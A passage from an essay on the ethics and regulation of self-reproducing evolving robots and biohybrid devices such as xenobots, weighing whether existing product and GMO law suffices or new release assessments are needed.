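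Fumiya Iida, who helped build the "mother" robot that assembled others from cubes, was more relaxed. In *How We Built a Robot That Can Evolve* (2015), he wrote that such robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". That was a fair description of his own machine, whose offspring were too simple to build anything. But he expected engineers to remove that limit and saw no reason why later robots couldn't become mothers themselves, so the limit can't justify his use of "always".

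The urgency depends on how soon such robots arrive. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first ones within a decade. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. Almost every machine in the preceding sections evolved in a computer or under close supervision and then stopped changing. Ordinary product law can assign responsibility for these machines to the manufacturer who approves the final design.

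If robots did keep evolving after release, responsibility would be harder to assign. Eiben and colleagues favour requiring that the process serve human interests and that at least one person understand how it works and what it could do to others. Nobody yet understands physical robot evolution well enough to meet the second requirement, as they acknowledge, so by their standard nobody should release such robots yet.

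#### Living machines

Mestre and colleagues imagine devices, built with invertebrate muscle, that clean microplastics from the sea. The devices stay near the release site and degrade after a while, but animals still eat them. A person who judges actions by their consequences would compare the damage this causes with the harm of leaving the plastic there. Someone who thinks it wrong to damage the sea at all might refuse to release the devices even if they did more good than harm. More testing could show how many animals eat the devices, but it wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

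Mestre and colleagues searched for publications on biohybrid devices and found 1,648. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and five of those were relevant. This shows that researchers seldom make ethics a main subject, though they may still discuss it in the body of a paper. The team wants risk assessments for each use, attention to the natural environment and a say for the people affected.

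Others hold that existing rules are enough. The strongest evidence is a finding by Germany's biosafety commission, reported by Bouchaut and Asveld, that most applications of synthetic biology still fit within current law on genetic engineering. The commission made an exception for future self-replicating systems with no natural counterpart. Blackiston's view of the xenobots also supports restraint in adding rules, since he compares their muscles and cilia to windup toys and calls their replication fragile. Kriegman suggests that the most pressing ethical concern in xenobot research may be the carbon footprint of the simulations.

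Mestre and colleagues reply that they want public participation and careful thought, not more bureaucracy. They warn that a field without its own standards risks a panic and blunt laws later. Their later work goes further. *Biohybrid Robotics: Emergence, Regulation and Consequence*, a policy note by Afzal, Cook and colleagues (2026), calls the existing rules fragmented and argues for regulation that anticipates the technology. Mestre and Astakhov (2026), in *Biohybrid robotics and the case for boundary ethics*, prefer a flexible approach that researchers from different fields negotiate together. This may suit a laboratory, but a reviewer deciding whether a design may be released into a pond needs limits that don't depend on who is involved.

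Bouchaut and Asveld propose defining a biological entity by its capacity to "interact meaningfully with living systems" or facilitate biological processes. This definition would cover a xenobot without requiring anyone to decide whether it is alive, but taken literally, it might also cover fertilizer. A xenobot with an unaltered genome would still not be a GMO, so the wider definition alone would not require permission to release it.

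Critics of new regulation are right about machines that no longer change after sale, because product law already imposes duties and provides for recalls and liability. Their case is weaker for living constructs, because EU law can require a full risk assessment for a construct with one added gene, while its GMO rules require none for an otherwise identical construct without that gene. A narrow remedy would be to require an assessment before anyone releases a viable engineered construct, whether or not its genome has changed. Lawmakers would have to define "engineered" carefully so that gardeners don't need a permit to plant a grafted apple tree.
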